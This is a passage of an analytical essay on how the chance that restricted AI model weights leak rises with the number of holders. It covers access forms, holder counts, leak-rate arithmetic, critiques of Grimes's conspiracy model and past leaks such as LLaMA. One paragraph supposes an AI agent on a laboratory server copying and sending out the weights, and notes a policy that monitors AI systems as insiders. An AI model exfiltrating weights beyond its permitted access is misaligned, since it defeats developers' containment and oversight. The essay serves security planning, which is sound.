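# How the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who hold restricted model weights

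## Restricted weights, their holders and what counts as a leak

The AI models behind chatbots, and many scientific models, consist mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Developers store weights as files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run or alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, some keep them inside the company, and others give copies to approved researchers or partner organisations who promise not to pass them on. Google DeepMind offers the weights of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, under a licence of this kind. Meta took the same approach with its first LLaMA language model in 2023, and the weights soon leaked.

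Recipients are the people and organisations to whom the developer grants a copy of the weights, and a tier is a group of recipients with the same conditions of access. How many vetted researchers can receive copies before containment becomes implausible can't be determined until the developer has set two numbers. The containment period is how long the weights must stay restricted for the restriction to serve its purpose. The leak tolerance is the highest chance of a leak during that period that the developer accepts. For example, a developer might want a containment period of three years and accept a 5 per cent chance of a leak.

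Many people think the size of the group matters. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue for people who draft safety standards, include an entry on weights that leak after a developer has granted access to a select group. They write that the risk can increase as more people gain access, and that the source of a leak becomes harder to identify. A recipient who leaks has a fair chance of remaining anonymous among three hundred, but not among three, where each recipient knows that an investigator has few places to look. The catalogue gives no figures for either of these separate effects and leaves its users to estimate likelihood themselves.

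### Files, downloads and hosted access

Weights leak easily because they are small compared with the effort of producing them. Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta has published, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for the memory needed to load the model. One external hard drive can hold that much, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in under two hours. Rounding each weight to 8 bits halves the size. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and fits on a memory stick.

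Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed to run the 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B cost about $300,000 or more, not including servers. This cost limits who can run a stolen copy of a very large model, although people can rent the hardware instead of buying it. It does little to stop people from passing a copy on.

Developers can give outsiders the benefit of a model in several ways, which differ in where the file ends up.

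| Form of access | What the outsider receives | Who can copy the weights | What the developer can do afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open release | The files, without vetting | Anyone | Publish a newer version |
| Gated download | The files, after vetting and a signed licence | Recipients and everyone who can reach their storage | Refuse further downloads; take action against a recipient who breaks the licence |
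| Hosted access | Use of the model on machines that the developer or a trusted party runs | Staff who can reach those machines | Monitor use, change filters, close accounts, shut the model down |

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats access as a spectrum and draws the critical line where weights become publicly available, because beyond it the developer can no longer update safety filters, revoke access or watch for suspicious patterns of use. Gated download fits awkwardly into this scheme. The weights are still legally restricted, and most of the world does not have them, but the developer loses its technical controls once a user downloads them. As Zhang also points out, that user can copy, modify and redistribute the file where the developer cannot see. The developer then has only the licence to rely on. Gipiškis and colleagues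 see an advantage in such agreements, since the developer needs to vet each user only once, but consider them often of limited use in practice against unauthorised use or distribution.

### Public leaks, silent theft and informal sharing

"The weights leaked" can describe events with very different consequences.

In a public leak, someone posts the weights where anyone can download them. The developer will normally find out, since it can find the file too. Finding the person responsible is harder. If every recipient has the same file, the leaked file doesn't show whose copy it was. Traceable copies, each carrying a mark unique to its recipient, are meant to solve this problem.

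In a silent theft, an outsider copies the weights and keeps them private. An intruder on a university server leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing, and the developer cannot see the thief running the model on private machines. A developer has some chance of noticing a theft from its own data centre. For example, it can cap the speed of outgoing connections so that copying the weights takes long enough for someone to notice. Gipiškis and colleagues list this measure and add that it works only if the cap applies to every outgoing connection everywhere the weights are stored. Each gated download creates another such place, with connections that the developer does not control.

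The third case is sharing beyond the licence but within a trusted circle. A licensed researcher gives the folder to a collaborator at another university, who would probably have passed the vetting anyway. This breaks the licence, but no stranger gets the model, and a developer might reasonably not call it a failure of containment. But the collaborator can now copy the weights too, is not on any list of licence holders, and may be less strict about the next request. The developer learns of the sharing only if somebody mentions it, perhaps by naming the model in a paper from a laboratory without a licence.

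So the developer can directly observe only public leaks. A tier with no known leak after two years may have had no leaks, or several thieves may have stolen its weights and had good reason to keep quiet. A leak rate based on known cases is therefore mostly a rate of public leaks, and it underestimates total losses.

### Why the first public leak is decisive

Suppose a student with access to restricted weights puts them on a file-sharing network. A stranger needs some disk space and a few hours to download them. Anyone who has finished downloading can share the file with others, so the number of copies can grow without the student doing anything more. The developer can send takedown notices to the websites it knows about, and cooperative sites will remove the file. These notices don't affect copies on private disks, and they do little about a peer-to-peer network, where downloaders supply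 each other and there is no central host to receive a complaint.

The developer also has no technical means of reaching the copies. A hosted service can check the user's account at every request, and the developer can close the account, but a file of weights works without any contact with the developer. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw and publishes a corrected version, the correction reaches only those who choose to install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe of open-weight models generally in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Someone who wants the flaw will keep the old file. Tse and colleagues also describe how a user can strip out a model's safety training and circulate the altered version, so that one person's work serves everyone who downloads it. They call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any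 time but can never reverse that decision. A public leak is also irreversible, but the developer doesn't choose it.

The number to calculate is the chance of at least one leak, because once one public leak has ended the restriction, a second adds almost nothing to the damage. For example, over three years, one tier might have a 10 per cent chance that a single recipient leaks the weights, and no other risk. In a second tier, ten recipients use the same storage company, and the only risk is a 1 per cent chance that an intruder there takes all ten copies and posts them. The first tier is ten times as likely to lose its weights, but a developer who compared averages would consider the two equally safe, because both average 0.1 leaks.

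The number to compare with the leak tolerance is therefore the chance of at least one leak during the containment period, which equals one minus the chance that everyone with access keeps the weights private throughout. This rule fits silent theft less well, because each thief gains separately and a developer may care a great deal whether the thief is a fraud ring or a foreign weapons programme. If the restriction is meant to keep the weights from one particular adversary, the relevant number is the chance that the adversary steals them or that they leak publicly, since a public leak would serve the adversary just as well.

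### Counting holders

The holders of restricted weights are all the people able to copy them, whether or not the licence allows it. The developer's register of recipients badly undercounts these people. When a laboratory signs a licence, its researchers and students usually work on a shared server and can open the folder containing the weights. So can the system administrators, who can typically read every folder. The university's nightly backup creates a second copy, which is managed by different administrators and may survive after the laboratory has deleted its own. If the laboratory rents its computing, some of the cloud company's staff may also be able to reach the disks. Many developers also distribute their files through a model hub, a website that stores models and handles requests for access, and the hub has its own administrators.

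The count should also include people who hold derived copies. Researchers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or compress it, then store the result somewhere else, often with less care than the original. A person who can access only the fine-tuned version is still a holder, because that version contains nearly everything in the original. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, produces a small file of adjustments that is useless without the full weights, so a person with access to only this file is not a holder. A person with a distilled model, which is a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one, should count as a holder if it retains the ability that led the developer to restrict the original.

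People who leave remain holders for as long as they have a copy of the weights or access to them, even after their contract ends. For example, a doctoral student who takes a job elsewhere may keep a copy on a laptop, and their account on the old server may stay open for months.

Suppose a tier has 50 licensed laboratories, with invented but modest numbers for each. Twelve people per laboratory can open the folder that holds the weights: the lead researcher, three staff scientists, five students, two system administrators and a technician at the company that runs the backups. That makes 600 holders, although the register lists only 50 names. If each laboratory replaces three of its 12 people every year and nobody checks what the leavers take with them, then after two years 18 people per laboratory, or 900 in all, have had access, and any of them may still have the file.

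Overlaps, by contrast, reduce the count. If one company runs the backups for all 50 laboratories, the 50 technicians may be the same four people, and the initial count falls from 600 to 554. This is hardly safer, because a single intruder at that company could reach every copy.

A person with access for a decade also has more chances to leak the weights than one with access for a month, so the natural unit is the holder-year, one holder with access for one year. Two hundred holders with access for six months make 100 holder-years, and the 600 holders in the example make 600 in their first year. The developer's own staff are holders too, but they would have access without the tier, so a developer who wants to know what the tier adds should count them separately. Almost none of the other holders appear in the developer's records, so the developer has to ask each applicant who can read the storage,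 who runs the backups and what happens when someone leaves.

### A dispute over who is an insider

Hosted access keeps the weights file away from users, but people still have to run the machines. How many of them count as having access to the weights depends on how access is defined, as a dispute over the security promises of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, committed the company to an "ASL-3 Security Standard" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) for its more dangerous models. The standard required the weights to be highly protected against a list of attackers that included criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. A footnote exempted "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request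 temporary access. The footnote did not say whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong written when version 2.2 applied, Habryka argued that the company was in breach. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, among other attackers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Claude from many of their data centres, so those centres had to hold copies of the weights. An espionage team at one of these firms, backed by a senior executive, would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and, in Habryka's view, could extract the weights without great difficulty.

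Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company made no exceptions to the standard for cloud environments. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, answered that the scenario lay outside the policy's scope, since "insider" could naturally cover people at partner firms who have authorised access. Habryka thought this reading of the word was too broad. He estimated that the exempt group would contain 50 to 100 people on his own reading and 2,000 to 3,000 on Karnofsky's, or 20 to 60 times as many. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner firms had authorised access to the weights. He had understood the exemption to mean access to the weights themselves, but the footnote referred to access to systems that process them. He asked around but could not explain the wording.

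The argument was about what Anthropic had promised. Counting holders doesn't require settling that, but it does require judging whether a technician with physical access to a machine can get the weights out of it. Karnofsky guessed that people who can log in to the same machines, but lack authorised access to the weights, would find this quite difficult, though he said he was not confident. Habryka believed that a competent team with physical access would succeed, but he put the chance that any of the three firms would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at only about 6 per cent. Neither had tested this. Given that uncertainty, a developer does better to count such people as a separate group with a lower leak rate than to leave them out, which would assume a rate of zero.

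The text has since changed. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the 2025 footnote as a minor revision. Earlier wording had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026, and further versions followed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026, keeps a commitment to maintain or improve the "ASL-3 protections". It also sets out a plan to search the logs of the company's AI development for worrying behaviour by insiders, a term that here includes AI systems as well as humans. It makes sense to include AI systems in a tier too. If a laboratory lets an AI agent work on the server where it stores the weights, with permission to read the folder and send files out, the agent can copy them, and a count of people alone would leave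 it out.

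## From one holder's leak rate to the whole tier's

To calculate the chance of a leak from the number of holders, a developer needs the per-holder leak rate, p. This is the chance that one holder causes a leak in one year, whether on purpose, through carelessness or by being hacked. Good estimates of p are hard to find, but calculating the whole tier's chance of a leak from a given p is simple, and doing so shows how accurate the estimate needs to be.

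Suppose p is 1 in 1,000. One holder then gets through a year without a leak with probability 0.999, and two holders who have nothing to do with each other both get through it with probability 0.999 × 0.999. For n holders over t years there are nt holder-years to get through, and the chance that all of them pass without a leak is (1 − p)^(nt). The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

leak probability = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

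For small p this is very close to 1 − e^(−pnt), where e is about 2.718. For a given p, only the number of holder-years matters, so 100 holders for one year are as risky as 10 holders for ten years. The formula is a starting point, because real holders share servers and influence one another, and some are far riskier than others.

The invented tier of 50 laboratories with 12 holders each has 600 holders. If each holder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 45 per cent in the first year and 83 per cent over three years. A developer who counted only the 50 names on the register would calculate 5 and 14 per cent.

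At the same rate, 10 holders have a 1 per cent chance of a leak in a year, 100 holders 9.5 per cent, 1,000 holders 63 per cent and 3,000 holders 95 per cent. The risk is almost proportional to the number of holders at first, then levels off, because an extra holder makes a difference only if everyone else has kept the weights private. In a small tier everyone else almost always has, so a newcomer adds nearly the full 0.1 percentage points. In a tier of 1,000, there is only a 37 per cent chance that everyone else has, so a newcomer adds 0.037 points. The added risk falls only because someone else is more likely to have leaked the weights already, so the fall isn't a good reason for a developer to admit more people.

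Risk adds up in the same way across pathogen laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* describes the pandemic risk from one research facility in one year as probably low, but much higher when added up over many facilities and years.

### The largest tier for a given tolerance

The formula also works backwards. If L is the leak tolerance, the largest permissible number of holders is

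n = ln(1 − L) / (t × ln(1 − p)), or roughly −ln(1 − L) / (pt)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a tolerance of 10 per cent, −ln(0.9) is 0.105, so the developer can afford 0.105/p holder-years in total. For 50 per cent the figure is 0.693/p. Rounded limits for four leak rates are as follows.

| Per-holder leak rate (p) | 10% tolerance, one year | 10% tolerance, three years | 50% tolerance, one year | 50% tolerance, three years |
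| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 in a million | 26,000 | 8,800 | 173,000 | 58,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,050 | 350 | 6,900 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 105 | 35 | 690 | 230 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 3 | 69 | 23 |

For a three-year period, each limit is a third as large, because the same number of holder-years has to cover three times as long. Even raising the tolerance from 10 to 50 per cent multiplies the limit by only 6.6. Moving from the value of p in the top row to the one in the bottom row divides it by 2,500, so most of the uncertainty about how large a tier can be comes from uncertainty about p.

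A developer who wants three years of containment and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a leak over that time could admit about 4,300 holders if each has a 4 in a million chance of leaking the weights per year. That is more than 350 laboratories of 12. At 1 in 10,000 the limit is 171 holders, or 14 laboratories, and at 1 in 1,000 it is 17 holders, or one laboratory.

If the number of holders changes, the developer should add up the holder-years. Suppose the 50 laboratories each replace three people a year and everyone who leaves keeps the file. The number of holders then rises steadily from 600 to 900 over two years, giving 1,500 holder-years instead of 1,200. With p at 1 in 10,000, the chance of a leak over those two years is 14 per cent instead of 11.

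### A rate from three exposed conspiracies

The figure of 4 in a million comes from Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes set out to show that if NASA had faked the moon landings, or drug companies were hiding a cure for cancer, somebody would have talked by now. He assumed that conspirators generally try to keep the secret and that a single leak from any of them, deliberate or accidental, ends it. Both assumptions suit restricted weights. However, he left out exposure by outsiders, so his rate doesn't include hacking, which a developer has to count.

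In his model, φ is the chance that at least one of N people leaks within a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N. He treats φ as a constant yearly failure rate, so the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−tφ).

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA), in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee experiment in 1972, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis to study them. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unscientific forensic methods at the FBI in 1998. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest p consistent with that assumption.

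| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Person-years | Grimes's p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 180,000 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 167,500 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 245 in a million |

He then used the lowest of the three rates to work out how many people can keep a secret with at most a 5 per cent chance of exposure. The middle row below gives his limits. (His table has 2,531 for five years, but his text and formula both give 2,521.) The bottom row repeats the calculation with the FBI rate.

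| Years of secrecy | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest group at 4.09 in a million | 2,521 | 1,257 | 838 | 628 | 502 | 418 | 313 | 251 | 125 |
| Largest group at 245 in a million | 42 | 21 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Grimes deliberately used 4 in a million, the lowest of his three estimates, because the case against a moon-landing hoax is stronger if even very discreet conspirators would have failed. That optimism about secrecy does harm when a developer uses his number to set the size of a tier, because a low p makes a large tier look safe.

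### Which tolerance makes 1,000 people too many

Grimes concludes in his abstract that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable". At his preferred rate, though, 1,000 people would take about 245 years on average to leak. The chance of exposure would be 4 per cent in the first ten years and would reach 50 per cent after about 170 years.

The claim makes sense only with the 5 per cent limit from his table, which 1,000 people reach after twelve and a half years. But when he tests particular conspiracy theories, he calls failure imminent once the chance of exposure exceeds 95 per cent, which 1,000 people would take more than 700 years to reach. "Quickly" would be fair at the FBI rate, which would give them an even chance of exposure within three years.

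The 5 per cent limit suits a developer's purpose better than Grimes's, because a developer needs the chance of a leak to be low. Dismissing a conspiracy theory because nobody has talked requires a high chance that somebody would have. Even so, a group with a 5 per cent risk over twelve years may well be too large for a developer.

### Errors in the mathematics

Three days after the paper appeared, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that some of the paper's curves were impossible. Besides groups of constant size, Grimes had modelled groups that shrink as members die or leave. In one example, 5,000 conspirators halve in number every ten years and p is 5 in a million. His curve for the chance that the secret has come out by a given year rises to 12 per cent after 14 years and then falls, which is impossible because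 a secret that has come out stays out.

The mistake was to multiply the failure rate at the end of the period by the length of the whole period, as though the group had been at its final size from the start. Grimes accepted the point the same morning. *Correction* (Grimes 2016), published in March, adds up the failure rate over time instead, which is nearly the same as adding up holder-years. The chance of exposure in the example then keeps rising until it levels off at about 30 per cent. For a single event whose participants are 40 years old on average and gradually die off, the original paper put the 5 per cent limit at around 650 people, and the corrected figure is around 1,328 people within ten years. The results for groups of constant size, on which his conclusions rest, did not change.

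Grimes's formula for constant groups also caps the leak rate at one a year, because it uses φ, a probability that cannot exceed 1, as the rate. The correction left this cap in place. However many people share the secret, the chance of exposure in the first year never exceeds 63 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes at least three years. For the 411,000 people he counts for the moon landings, he gets 3.68 years to reach 95 per cent, where the standard formula gives 1.8.

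The cap also makes Grimes's results depend on the unit of time. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) converted the same leak rate to a weekly one and found that the chance of a leak among 886,640 drug-company employees would reach 95 per cent in 45 weeks. With years as the unit, his formula gives about 160 weeks for the same people and leak rate.

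A developer has no reason to use his formula instead of the standard one. The two nearly agree for small groups with low leak rates, and his table of group sizes is within 1 per cent of the standard result. The difference matters when n times p is large. For 600 holders, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking per year, his formula gives a 74 per cent chance of a leak over three years and the standard one gives 83 per cent.

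### Objections to the data

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, argued that even a corrected model would be a standard probability curve "with some improbable assumptions plugged into it". Grimes used only three cases, all involving large American institutions, two of them in law enforcement or security, where keeping secrets is part of the job. His sample included no small groups and, unavoidably, no conspiracies that remain secret. The head counts were guesses. For PRISM, Grimes used 30,000, the entire staff of the NSA, but Robbins thought the number who really knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens.

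Robbins had also raised objections in the thread that nmrqip started, and Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, answered them in February 2016. Bauch said that a paper can apply old mathematics to a new question, that the conclusions used only groups of constant size, and that three estimates of p were an improvement because there had been none before. He added that Grimes had used the lowest estimate and discussed the limits of all three, and that others could add more. Richard Tol, another commenter, agreed that the contribution must lie in the data, but thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Bauch is right that the main results hold despite the error. But his defence of the estimates suits Grimes's purpose better than a developer's, because a developer needs to know roughly what p is, and two of the three values differ by a factor of 60.

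The head counts alone could explain a difference that large. If 300 people knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives a rate of about 1 in 2,400, a hundred times higher. For the FBI, Grimes used the modern forensic staff of 500, although 28 analysts worked on the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. With 28 people, the rate is about 1 in 230. Holders of weights are easier to count, because file permissions show who can open a folder, whereas nobody keeps a list of people who know an embarrassing secret.

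Using only exposed secrets pushes the estimate the other way. If nine other groups of the same size kept similar secrets for just as long and were never found out, the true rate is about a tenth of the estimate. Grimes acknowledged this bias but thought his generous head counts more than made up for it. He may be right, but he had no way of measuring either effect.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022), a philosopher's critique of the paper, also notes that the Tuskegee experiment began in 1932. Grimes counts only from 1947, when in his view the study became unethical because penicillin was available. Hagen replies that the men were deceived from the beginning, and that what matters is how long people kept the secret. Counting 40 years instead of 25 lowers the rate from about 4 to 2.6 in a million. Hagen takes the longer period as proof that Grimes's analysis is invalid, since thousands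 of people evidently can keep a secret for four decades. That conclusion is too strong, because even at Grimes's own rate a group of 6,700 has about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years. The case is evidence against the claim that large conspiracies fail "quickly", but not against the formula.

Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also made disclosures. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. This is a good objection to Grimes's account of conspiracies, but weights are different because a stranger who downloads a leaked model can run it and see that it works without having to trust the person who posted it. If several leaks preceded the exposure that Grimes counted, his rate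 is too low for weights, where the first leak is decisive.

The criticisms don't undermine the basic arithmetic, but they give a developer good reason not to rely on the rate of 4 in a million. A rate drawn from restricted releases of weights would be more relevant, but there have been so few that the developer would have to estimate p from one leak or none.

### Estimating the rate when nothing has leaked

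When a tier has accumulated T holder-years without a leak, an upper bound on p is more useful for planning than the obvious estimate of zero. The chance of no leak in T holder-years is e^(−pT), which falls to 5 per cent when pT reaches 3.0. A higher p would make the clean record even less likely, so the 95 per cent upper bound on p is about 3/T.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, explains that regulators require the rule when a suspected side effect has not appeared in trials. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has the side effect, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 500.

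For the tier of 600 holders, two years without a leak make 1,200 holder-years, ignoring turnover, and give an upper bound of 1 in 400 per holder per year. At that rate, the chance of a leak in the next two years would be 95 per cent. The same is true of any clean record projected over an equal period, because the bound is the rate at which a record of that length would have a one-in-twenty chance of being clean. The upper bound is higher than a best guess would be. A developer who began by considering every rate equally plausible would now put the chance at one half, and one who had reason to expect low rates would put it lower. But the record alone gives little support for a figure of 5 per cent.

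To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs 3,000 holder-years without a leak. For 1 in 10,000 it needs 30,000, and for 4 in a million it needs 750,000, which would take the 600 holders 1,250 years. To support a tolerance of 5 per cent from experience alone, the developer needs a leak-free record with about 58 times as many holder-years as it is planning for, or about 28 times as many for a tolerance of 10 per cent.

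All this assumes that the developer would have noticed a leak. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for reviewers of medical studies, recommends that when a study reports zero events, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. A developer will normally notice a public leak but may never hear of a silent theft. If the developer would detect only half of all leaks, the upper bound doubles to 6/T.

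### Estimating the rate from a single leak

Observation usually stops at the first leak, because the weights are then public. If that leak comes after T holder-years, the natural estimate of p is 1/T. This estimate is very uncertain, and if the risk per holder-year stays constant, the same formula gives the size of the uncertainty.

Suppose p were very low. Then a leak within T holder-years would be a surprise, and the chance of one drops to 2.5 per cent when p is about 0.025/T. If p were very high, it would be surprising that the weights lasted so long, and the chance of getting through T holder-years drops to 2.5 per cent when p is about 3.7/T. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from 0.025/T to 3.7/T, and its upper end is nearly 150 times its lower end. (The upper end is higher than the 3/T for a clean record partly because this interval allows for error in both directions.)

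If a tier of 100 holders leaks after six months, T is 50 holder-years and the natural estimate of p is 1 in 50. The interval runs from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 14. At the lower end, a new tier of 100 people would have a 5 per cent chance of a leak in its first year, and at the upper end it would almost certainly leak in that time. A single leak still rules out very low rates. If p were 4 in a million, the chance of a leak within 50 holder-years would be 1 in 5,000.

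By the same calculation, each of Grimes's cases is compatible with a wide range of leak rates. Even if he counted the right people for PRISM, one exposure after 180,000 person-years is compatible with any rate from 0.14 to 20 per million person-years. The bottom of that range is 29 times lower than Grimes's estimate, which he calls an extreme lower bound because he assumed that exposure was at least as likely as not by the time it happened. The true rate could be below his estimate because Snowden may have leaked early by chance. For the FBI case, the range is 8 to 1,230 per million person-years.

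These intervals cover only chance variation in when leaks happen. Judgements about whether past cases resemble the next one can matter far more, as a dispute over virus research shows. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, reports that Lipsitch and Inglesby used records of infections in high-security laboratories to estimate a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year. Fouchier, who worked on such viruses, started from the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own research, and arrived at one pandemic every 33 billion years. A developer who believes its recipients are more careful than those who leaked before is making the same kind of adjustment, and should be able to justify its size.

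## Leaks and non-leaks in past restricted releases

Reliable counts of holder-years are rare for past releases, because developers seldom publish how many people had the weights, and outsiders often know only to within a week or two how long the weights took to leak. Five releases between 2022 and 2024 ended in a public leak, though one of those leaks is unconfirmed. A sixth, AlphaFold 3, has gone almost two years without a public leak.

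| Release | Who received the weights early | How many | Time until the leak | What the developer did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion (August 2022) | Researchers who applied | Just over 1,000 | About a week or less | Published the weights days later, as planned |
| LLaMA (February 2023) | Researchers whom Meta approved case by case | 4,000, by one account | 7 days | Sent takedown requests and kept its release policy |
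| SDXL 0.9 (June 2023) | Researchers with an academic email address, testers, community creators | Unknown | Two and a half weeks at most | Opened the download to everyone |
| Mistral's "miqu" (January 2024) | Early customers | "A few" | Four months at most | Asked for attribution |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Unclear | Unknown | Shortly before the open release | Published the weights as planned |
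| AlphaFold 3 (November 2024) | Academics and other non-commercial researchers | Unknown | No confirmed leak | Still restricts the weights |

### Models that were about to become public

In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI opened the first stage of its image generator's release to researchers and said a public release would follow soon. Hugging Face, which runs a large model hub, hosted the weights for researchers with access. There were just over a thousand of them, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*.

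The Stable Diffusion weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, before the public release. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* is dated 17 August 2022, about a week after the research stage began, but it mainly concerns the fake pornographic images of celebrities that 4chan users made with the model, so the leak may have come a little earlier. Emad Mostaque, the chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate", according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* (2022). He also pointed to the software's filter for undesirable images, which users could switch off. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, dates the open release to 22 August. If 1,000 people had the weights for a week, that adds up to about 19 holder-years, and one leak in that time suggests a rate of about 5 per cent per holder per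 year.

Stability AI also had more than 10,000 beta testers, who used the model without receiving the weights. Counting them as holders would make the leak rate look eleven times lower. A developer estimating how often weights leak should also exclude cases where someone uses another person's account to reach a restricted hosted model, because the unauthorised user does not get the weights.

In June 2023 Stability AI did much the same with SDXL 0.9, a larger image model. It offered the weights under a non-commercial research licence to people who applied with an academic email address, and planned an open release of version 1.0 for mid-July. Civitai (2023), a website for sharing image models, logged what followed. Some testers and community creators also had early access. By about 9 July the model had reached torrent sites, where users download files from one another, and malicious files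 were circulating under its name. Stability AI then quietly opened the download to everyone. Two days later it required applications again, but accepted all of them. Neither the company's announcement nor Civitai's log gives the number of approved researchers, so a leak rate can't be calculated from this case.

The evidence for a leak of Llama 3.1 405B is thinner. GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that almost 820 gigabytes had leaked accidentally through a Hugging Face repository. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* gives the size as 763.84 GB and says the repository's owner apparently failed to make it private in time. The two sizes match if NewBeeNLP's figure is in binary gigabytes, which are about 7 per cent larger than decimal ones. Both are close to the model's known size of 810 gigabytes,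 so the file was plausibly genuine, although neither account is confirmation from Meta. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* dates the official release to 23 July 2024, the day the reports were spreading. If the reports are right, someone left the repository public by mistake, and that person may not have been on any list of approved researchers.

All three models were due for open release within weeks, so holders had little reason for restraint. Whoever posted Stable Diffusion gave the public a few extra days with a model that its developer wanted everyone to have. Posting weights that are meant to stay restricted for years would do more damage and could bring a harsher response. But people shut out for years also have more reason to press a recipient for a copy than people who could simply wait for Stable Diffusion. The added reason for restraint probably outweighs this pressure. If so, 5 per cent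 is too high for a tier that is meant to last, but these releases don't show by how much.

### LLaMA's first week

The LLaMA release is more informative, because Meta had set no date for releasing the models publicly and the timing of the leak is fairly clear. Meta (2023) announced the four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights, on 24 February. Applicants had to accept a non-commercial research licence, and Meta decided case by case which academics, government and civil-society researchers, and industrial laboratories would get the files.

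The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop both say a torrent appeared on 4chan on Friday, 3 March. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) says it appeared on Thursday evening, Indian time. A one-day difference changes the leak rate by about a sixth, which hardly matters given how uncertain the number of holders is.

Meta would not discuss the origin of the leak with The Verge. Joelle Pineau, managing director of Meta AI, said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". An approved researcher may have passed the files on, or somebody may have gained approval under false pretences. Either would be a leak by a holder, but stricter vetting would mainly help prevent the second. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked model with the official one for The Verge and found they matched. This suggests Meta had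 not put a different mark in each recipient's files, because the marks would have made the two copies differ.

Users soon put copies on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on Hugging Face. Meta responded with copyright takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that one GitHub repository went offline after such a request, and that the head of Hugging Face warned users against uploading the weights. These measures did not affect the torrents. CyberScoop noted that someone filed a request on Meta's own GitHub page to have the torrent link added.

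The hardware needed to run the model was also a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. *Runaway LLaMA*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one user who ran the largest version on a single data-centre processor and another who ran the version with 13 billion weights on a laptop. By then the licence constrained only researchers who wanted to comply with it. A Stanford team that had fine-tuned LLaMA, for example, held back its own weights while it discussed the matter with Meta.

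Meta defended its approach to Vice, saying that it balanced responsibility and openness. In a letter that June (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that, with so few protections, Meta should have known the model would spread. Their criticism has merit, because a developer that approves thousands of strangers within days and gives them identical files has made only a modest attempt at containment. LLaMA's leak rate is therefore better evidence about loosely run tiers than about carefully run ones.

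### How many people had LLaMA

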